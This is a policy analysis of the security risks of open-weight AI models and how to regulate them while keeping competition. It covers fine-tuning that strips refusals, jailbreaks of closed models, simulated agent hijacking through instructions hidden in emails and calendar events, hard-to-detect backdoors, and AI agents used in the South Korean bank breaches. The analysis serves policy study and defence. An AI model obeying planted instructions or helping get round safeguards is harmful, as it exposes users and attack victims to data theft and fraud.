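# Regulating the Security Risks of Open-Weight AI Models While Preserving Competition

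## What is released when model weights are made public

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own or rented computers, and change it. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API). The most capable models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are closed. Open-weight models compete with these for much of the same work, often at a lower price, which is one reason governments hesitate to restrict open-weight models. The case for restriction starts from the fact that a developer cannot take back published weights.

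### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds them to predict the next word or word fragment (a token). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They begin as random values, and training adjusts them, over trillions of tokens of example text, towards values that predict well. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report for President Biden by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also names the architecture, the training procedure and the data as parts of a model. But the weights hold the result of training, which is the expensive part. The Paris company Mistral trained its Large 4 model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output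 model* (Franzen, 2026). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training and pays only for the bandwidth.

To run a model, a user needs not only the weights but also software to carry out its calculations, which is free, and must pay for fast processors with enough memory to hold the weights. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the largest of the current open models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Rounding every weight to four bits, a compression known as quantization, reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, still dozens of times what a good gaming graphics card can hold. Amazon's Ergo is smaller, at 1.1 trillion parameters, but its most compact official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors or eight of its B200s, according to *Amazon Ergo*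 (2026) from the German trade site KIberblick. Only 55 billion of Ergo's weights are used to compute any one token. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may need different weights.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run the biggest ones at home. Those who can't have to rent computing power, though the bill can be small. Amazon's cloud service charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. Many open-weight models are also far smaller. In mid-2025, some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, were about 400 times the size of others, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

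Running a model on one's own machines also keeps prompts from reaching the developer. A hospital or a bank may want this, but it means the developer cannot see misuse. NTIA considered both consequences.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. The user loads the weights into training software and supplies examples of the behaviour they want. The software adjusts the weights slightly towards that behaviour, and the user saves the result as a new file. People do this to teach a model a minority language or the conventions of a company's code. Users can also modify a model without new data by quantizing its weights, deleting the less important ones, or merging it with another model.

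The same procedure removes safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A trained refusal is a pattern in the weights, so further training can overwrite it. Amazon published Ergo on December 1, 2026, under a licence that forbids users from deliberately circumventing its safeguards. KIberblick found that versions with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face by the next day. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

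Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model and trains a second model to give similar answers. This doesn't require the strong model's weights, so closed models can be distilled too, but their developers can watch for suspicious accounts and block them. With an open-weight model, there is no account to block. The person copying it can also see the probability it gave to every possible next token, and the second model learns more from these probabilities than from the text alone. Ergo's licence doesn't say whether its outputs may be used to train other models.

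### Degrees of openness

Models with public weights are usually not "open-source", although news reports often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and the right to modify it, share it and use it for any purpose. A developer who publishes only the weights withholds the training data and usually much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check what it was trained on. Özcan and colleagues therefore prefer "open-weight", and argue that risk assessments should focus on the weights because they are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

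Several arrangements fall between a fully closed model and a fully open one. A developer can offer the model only as a hosted service, and may let customers fine-tune it there without giving them the weights. It can share the weights only with vetted researchers. It can also widen access in stages, so that problems show up while it can still halt the release.

Two of the leading open-weight releases of autumn 2026 followed this last pattern quickly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on November 5, about two weeks after the launch. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on October 6, planned roughly three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, and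 published the weights on October 29. Research on a model's social effects takes "multiple weeks, months, and sometimes years", according to a submission that NTIA quotes. A further difficulty is that Mistral kept training the model during the preview. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%, so the public can download a more capable model than the one preview users first tried.

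Licences also restrict how the weights may be used. Ergo's allows commercial use, modification and resale, but a company that hosts the model for others needs a separate contract with Amazon once its total revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Mistral's licence for Large 4 is also free until a firm sells hosting of the model, as KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains. Such terms work fairly well against a hosting company, which can be located and has revenue to lose, but they are weak against misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues take this as evidence that legal terms matter less than who has technical access to the weights.

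### The parties a rule could address

Several parties handle a published model, and each has a different kind of control over it. The developer decides whether to publish the model and is the only party that can test it before the public has it. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face stores the files and can delete them, but it cannot delete copies that people have already made. Mistral once released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could remove the model.

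Cloud providers rent out the processors, and they have more control over large models than small ones. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal order can be enforced. Most users of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro have little choice but to rent, whereas a model that fits on a laptop escapes this kind of control entirely. The firms that modify a model and build it into products come next, followed by the end users, who are numerous and often anonymous, and who commit any actual crimes.

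One company can hold several of these positions. Amazon developed Ergo, sells access to it through its cloud service Bedrock, and designs some of the chips it runs on.

### Who publishes leading models, and why

Three of the leading open-weight models of December 2026 come from China, the United States and France. The scores below are percentages from tests that Amazon ran itself (Amazon, 2026). AI SWE consists of software tasks from Amazon's businesses that the company kept out of Ergo's training. DeepSWE is a public test of software engineering, and Terminal-Bench Science is one of scientific computing.

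| Model | Developer | Weights public since | AI SWE | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | early November 2026 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 1, 2026 | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | October 29, 2026 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
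| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | closed | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |

How far the open models trail depends heavily on the task. Two of them beat both closed models on DeepSWE, but the open models are far behind on scientific computing. Ergo's lead on Amazon's private test is weak evidence of its general ability, because Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, gives it 38 points on its general index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47.

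These companies can give away expensive models and still make money by running them for customers. Moonshot charges for access to Kimi on its own servers, including a version that runs two to three times as fast. Amazon sells computing. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon is previewing a "Turbo" mode in which Ergo, on Amazon's own chips, produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 in the standard service. The hosting clauses in the Amazon and Mistral licences are consistent with this, since they give away the model but reserve the business of serving it at scale.

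Open weights also attract customers whom a closed service cannot easily reach. Mistral sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies that want to own the system they depend on. It also markets to security teams, whose legitimate requests sometimes look like attacks and are refused by closed models. Cost matters too. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies worried about their AI bills were shifting to cheaper open models. He has an interest in saying so, but Uber says it used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months.

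### The policy problem

The developer of a closed model can fix a mistake after launch by adding a filter, banning an account or switching the model off. An open-weight developer can't do this once the weights are public, so a government review must be finished before release to have full effect. But review takes time and money, and both burdens would fall on the firms whose cheaper models hold down the prices of closed ones. Even a few weeks' delay is serious in a market where Mistral, Moonshot and Amazon published the three models above within five weeks of one another. A rule can therefore make the public safer from one danger while leaving it more dependent on a few closed providers. The size of each effect depends on how fast the review is and which models it covers.

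### The US position from 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included a request for advice on open weights. NTIA held a public consultation, received 332 comments, and reported in July 2024. The report covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The definition's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards. NTIA proposed to judge such models by their marginal risk, meaning the additional risk from publishing their weights compared with what people could already do with closed models and other tools.

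NTIA weighed three options in *Policy Approaches*. Restricting publication might keep dangerous abilities from criminals and rival states, but it would hamper outside research, including safety research, and might drive investment abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing, and some commenters thought it would violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Leaving the market alone, or actively promoting openness, would burden developers least but leave the government uninformed about coming developments. NTIA recommended the third option, to monitor and prepare, though it conceded that this would cost the government a good deal and could burden small companies.

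NTIA recommended that the government take three steps. It should first collect evidence by encouraging standards and research and, where appropriate, compelling audits and disclosures. Its own experts should then evaluate that evidence, tracking among other things how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. Finally, it should act on the results, if necessary by restricting access to particular models. NTIA thought the evidence available in 2024 was not enough to determine whether restrictions were warranted or to rule them out permanently.

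As NTIA itself pointed out, a weakness of the plan is that evidence of a danger might appear only once a model with the dangerous ability already existed or was already public. If the model's weights are already public, that evidence comes too late. Monitoring can work only if closed models reach such an ability first and officials act before open models catch up. The capability lag, the time open models take to catch up, is therefore very important in the later debate.

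The federal government kept to the advice on restraint but dropped much of the monitoring. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, ending its reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. By that July, as Özcan and colleagues describe, no enforceable federal framework governed the release of open weights, and a senior White House adviser was describing American leadership in open models as a goal. The debate returned more sharply in the summer of 2026, over how the government should examine models before their release and what to do about Kimi K3, the Chinese model that Moonshot then trained further into K3.1 Pro.

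## The security risks of a public release

People debating the release of a model such as Kimi K3 often conflate three dangers: people who download the model may use it to commit crimes, its flaws may hurt those who rely on it, and its release may strengthen a rival state. Only criminal use depends heavily on the weights being public. A closed model can be just as flawed, and a government can use its own companies' models whether or not anyone else can download them.

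### Misuse, defects and help to a rival state

Misuse means deliberately using a model to harm other people. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In cybersecurity, misuse is hard to distinguish from legitimate work, because a criminal and a hired security tester may both ask for an exploit, a piece of code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. The tester has permission from the target's owner, but the model has no way to check this. The developer therefore has to either train the model to refuse both of them or trust the user.

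A defect is a property of the model that harms the person or company using it. The developer may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Training may also have left the model politically slanted or easy to deceive. A criminal can hijack an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as a calendar invitation. The criminal's involvement makes this case harder to classify, but vulnerability to hijacking still counts as a defect because the victim is the agent's user and a more robust model would have ignored the instructions.

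A release helps a rival state if it gives that state a military, intelligence or economic advantage it would otherwise lack. Whether it does depends largely on who publishes the weights. Meta's weights may have given Chinese military researchers a model they could not have built as easily themselves. The Chinese army gains little from a Chinese developer's release that it couldn't get by asking the developer. A Chinese model that is widely used abroad is harder to judge, because it gives the Chinese government no military advantage but may leave foreign companies dependent on Chinese suppliers.

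### What changes once the weights are public

Suppose a criminal asks a closed model for help breaking into a company's network. The model runs on computers that the developer or its partner controls, so software can scan his requests and staff can look for a pattern over several days. If they find one, they can close his account. He can open another under a false name, but then they have another chance to catch him.

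If a user runs a downloaded copy of a model on their own hardware, the developer can't see what they do with it and has no account to close. The user can also remove the model's trained refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Users may not need to do this themselves, because other people share altered copies, as they did with Ergo.

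The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't stop people from using the old one. The developer of a closed model has more control. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, examined OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5, its experts found a single jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get past refusals) that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked, so the repair may have been incomplete, but OpenAI could apply it to every user at once.

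Nobody can recall the copies of a publicly released model. If the model is so large that criminals have to rent processors, the rental company can cut them off, but they can take the same file to another company, perhaps in another country.

Because open weights cannot be recalled, the date of their release matters more than it does for a closed model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This restriction gave software owners some months to fix them before attackers had anything similar.

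The head start ended with GLM-5.3. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai (Zhipu), announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On the download page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison needs outside confirmation. The bypass rate matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting service, because anyone with the weights can remove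 the refusals. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders gain from the model too.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its scores on exploit benchmarks. Later training can therefore add dangerous abilities as well as remove safeguards. Few criminals have Z.ai's staff and computers, but a well-funded group might, and a model may become more capable than it was when testers measured its abilities on release day.

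The evidence on biological weapons is weaker and consists of test answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not score accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counted as much as a right one. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a test of virology knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, scored 38.6% on it against a human average of 22.6%, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and laboratory practice, which a written test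 can't measure. If a model did supply the missing knowledge, defence would be harder than in software, because a new vaccine takes months at best, while a company can sometimes install a software fix within hours.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's tests are relevant to both misuse and defects. Since September 2025, CAISI has published six evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, one jointly with AISI. The table covers the first five.

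| Published | Model tested | Main comparison models | Cyber ability | Security, safeguards and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | R1-0528 complied with 94% of jailbroken malicious requests (US models 8%) |
| Dec. 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | Cybench: 40.0% (GPT-5 73.5%) | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
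| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 32% (GPT-5.5 71%) | None reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | ExploitBench: 21.4% (Mythos Preview 57.2%) | No hijacks by public attacks; no refusals in 10 exploit tasks |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and leading US closed models | ExploitBench: 32% (GLM-5.2 24%) | Safeguards did not stop exploit development |

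Cybench and CTF-Archive-Diamond consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. ExploitBench is closer to real attacks. It gives the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards points for each stage between crashing the program and taking control of it. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24% between the two July reports, so small differences in score mean little.

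CAISI built agents on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, and planted malicious instructions in their work. On average, these agents were 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In simulation, some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

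A model's political bias can vary with the language it is used in. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American firm that tested the model only in English would miss most of the censorship, which would then reach its Chinese-speaking customers. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in its September evaluation, so the bias scores from the two evaluations can't be compared directly.

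By July 2026 resistance to hijacking had improved. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, planting them in emails, calendar events and documents, and selected the best for each of four malicious tasks. None of these attacks succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI's own software adapted to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. Chinese and open-weight models are therefore not inevitably easy to hijack. GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose but worked through all ten exploit tasks, which stated no such purpose.

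In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed US models with the extra filters that their developers use, but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as it would run on a user's own server. This comparison is fair to a company deciding what to install, but part of the gap comes from the filters, not the weights. CAISI also has a political brief. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Still, CAISI has published findings that suit his case less well, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

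*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a selection of their cyber tests, and they reported nothing on hijacking or bias. K3 took full control of the target in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The testers also ran K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result shows that K3 is a danger to small, badly protected companies but does not establish that it could break into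 a well-guarded one.

CAISI published its sixth evaluation on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. As of December 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists no later assessment of a Chinese model among its updates. Kimi K3.1 Pro has therefore been public for a month without a published CAISI assessment.

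### Backdoors and the limits of inspection

None of CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 describes a search for backdoors. Such searches are within its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the body's new name. Backdoors are technically difficult to find. An expert can read the instructions in ordinary software, but a weights file holds billions or trillions of numbers, with no labels to show which of them form a backdoor. A planted behaviour can be spread over many weights that also have legitimate functions.

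Testers can't reliably find a backdoor by trying inputs until one sets it off. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a particular sequence of five tokens triggers its backdoor, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible sequences. A tester who tried a billion every second would need about 300 million years to try them all. Good guesses help, since a saboteur might choose something meaningful, such as the name of a defence contractor. But a tester who finds nothing has not ruled out a trigger that nobody thought of.

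Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to inspect for defects, though inspection still can't be conclusive. Inspectors can check that the file contains only numbers and no hidden program that runs when someone loads it. They can run as many tests as their budgets allow without the developer's knowledge, and examine the calculations inside the model for unusual patterns. A digital fingerprint of the file also lets a company confirm that it is installing the model that CAISI tested. Customers of a closed service have no such assurance, because the developer can change the model at any time.

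Running the model on one's own computers eliminates the risk of sending prompts and documents to a developer abroad. Other risks remain. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own cloud servers, so its measurements reflect the weights and would apply on any other machine. A hijacked agent on a company's own server can still send data out if it has access to email or the internet, as the DeepSeek agents did in CAISI's simulation. The company can limit this by restricting the agent's access, but it can do less about bias or a coding model that quietly writes insecure programs.

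Some companies may be exposed to a model's security risks without knowing it. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A bank might test DeepSeek's model, reject it, and then buy customer-service software that contains a modified copy.

### Dependence on a rival state

CNAS argues in *Red Lines* that at least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable models with open weights, and that the leading models can already support intelligence analysis and the planning of military operations. Huxiu reports that power consumption and slow responses have kept the armed forces from using them widely. This argument is about Chinese AI in general, because the Chinese army would lose nothing if Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing weights, and might gain if foreign defenders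 could no longer study the models.

The House committee makes a different argument, about dependence on Chinese models. It compares them to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committee expects AI models to be harder to trace than radios on a tower. It also reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

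The comparison holds better for future models than for present ones. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it whatever Beijing or Moonshot decides, because the developer cannot recall the weights. This protects honest users as well as criminals, whereas a customer of a closed Chinese service could lose access within hours. Beijing could still withhold the next version, including fixes and improvements the company had planned around. That would harm the company, but it would have time to change supplier.

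### Recorded harm

The best-documented harm involving open-weight models is a series of attacks on South Korean financial firms that came to light on September 30, 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes them as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. On October 6, the reported toll was at least seven firms and 68,000 people. By October 14, the regulator had counted 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). By Shinhan Bank's count, the attacker exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 of its customers.

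Customers may have moved their money in response to the breaches. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reported that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. Deposits also move for other reasons, so the breaches may not account for the whole decline.

The technical evidence comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), a report by the American security firm CrowdStrike, which found the attacker's infrastructure. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that searches networks for weaknesses with little human help. ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. According to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and a closed model, Grok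 4.6, in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker. Personal details left in one session are inconsistent, and nobody has verified them.

The case establishes that criminals use open-weight models in serious attacks, but not that publishing the weights made these attacks possible. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike, which believes the attacker reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to AI models. If the reseller ran its own copy of the model, publishing the weights mattered. If it passed requests on to DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could have blocked them, and a closed model would have served the attacker equally well. The banks' weak defences also contributed. Park reported that regulators found security weaknesses at 130 of the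 555 financial firms they reviewed.

The known cases are few, consisting of one large case and some alleged military use of Meta's models, and they probably understate the harm. When a criminal runs a model privately, its developer has no log of the use. CrowdStrike learned which models the Korean attacker used only because the attacker had left folders of session records open to the internet. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can count the accounts it has banned. A low number of known incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

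### Misuse of closed models

Closed models don't prevent misuse either. Grok 4.6 helped the Korean attacker even though its developer could in principle have seen the requests, and AISI's experts got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious query they tried. A well-funded organisation can also easily evade account controls. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American closed models so they could copy the models' abilities.

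The developer of a closed model has a chance to respond once it notices misuse. How much this helps depends on how quickly it notices, and an attack on a bank may take only hours. The advantage also lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. Anyone who steals them can run the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer may not know that a copy exists.

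## What a release adds to the risk that already exists

Criminals can already use closed models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools, so a regulator shouldn't attribute to a new open-weight model all the harm that people could do with it. The relevant measure is the model's marginal risk, which is the harm expected if the developer publishes the weights minus the harm expected if it doesn't. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turns this idea into a procedure for assessing releases.

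The risk a release adds depends on what the developer would do otherwise. If the developer would keep the model unpublished, the regulator compares its release with the models and tools that people already have. If the developer would offer it as a closed service, the regulator compares the release with that service, including any misuse its filters would miss. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed service is safe, because its filters can fail too.

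### The six steps of an assessment

The assessor first defines the threat by stating who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a category, because finding software flaws and writing malware are different threats that need separate analyses. The second step is to establish how large the risk already is without open models, and the third is to list the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models. Finally, the assessor records the assumptions and uncertainties in the analysis.

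Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to the automated search for software flaws, as of February 2024. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until it crashes. They also had an advantage because they needed to find only one flaw, while defenders had to close them all. But defenders could run the same tools first, protect their systems in several layers, and pay outsiders to report flaws. The team knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose, and judged the marginal risk low. It reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and victims had already come forward.

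The team also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they couldn't establish by themselves that open models had increased the risk.

The low rating for cyber risk depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between the two sides. None of these is certain to hold in late 2026. The attacks on South Korean financial firms provide some of the evidence that was missing in 2024, because the attacker used open-weight models, though possibly through a service that could have refused. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has limits. It covers only known kinds of danger, and it has no step for weighing the risk of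 a release against its benefits or for working out how long a ban would keep an ability away from criminals.

### The argument against restriction

Opponents of restriction often use marginal risk in an argument like this:

1. People can already get equal ability from other models.
2. Publishing this model therefore adds little harm.
3. Blocking it would therefore prevent little harm.

Uren (2026) made a version of this argument in a cybersecurity newsletter that June, writing that the debate about restricting Claude Mythos was moot because open-weight models had caught up with the frontier.

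The claim of equal ability was too strong at the time. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released the same month, was probably the best open-weight model yet at cyber tasks but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. It was also weaker than Opus 4.8, which was already on public sale. The claim is fully true only when the equal model is also open-weight, because an attacker who could otherwise use only a closed model gains freedom from its filters and from the risk of losing an account. The size of that gain depends on how well the closed developer's safeguards work, and their record is mixed.

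Even then, the new model may add harm because it is cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared the costs of two models on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with the DeepSeek model.

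### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the capability lag by finding the first closed model that scored as high as a given open-weight model and counting the time between the two releases. AISI did this for cyber tasks, and so did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI had already measured the lag in general ability, which Raschka (2026) also measured in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

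| Measured by | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | Leading models since January, on average | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
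| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |

AISI's short tasks range from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step network attack that it later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on that test. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its estimates of both lags may be slightly too long.

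The figures in the table differ mainly because they cover different abilities. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, yet UK AISI and CAISI found it well below the frontier on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's two figures show the same pattern, though they are five months apart. This is likely because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, so open models had more catching up to do in cyber than in other areas. AISI warned in July that the short lag it reported did not predict how soon open models would match those jumps.

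The measured lag of open models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, so the lag measured on public benchmarks is probably shorter than the true lag.

Finally, the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops. This is why Kimi K3.1 Pro, though unchanged, was two months behind in early November and three months behind in early December. Raschka also points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

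An average score can also hide the ability that a regulator cares about. On Barry's index, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. But Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic put it in the same class as Mythos Preview because both can build a complete exploit without help, and by that measure the lag was under five months. A regulator worried about automated exploits needs to know when open models can first build them, which an average over many tests doesn't show.

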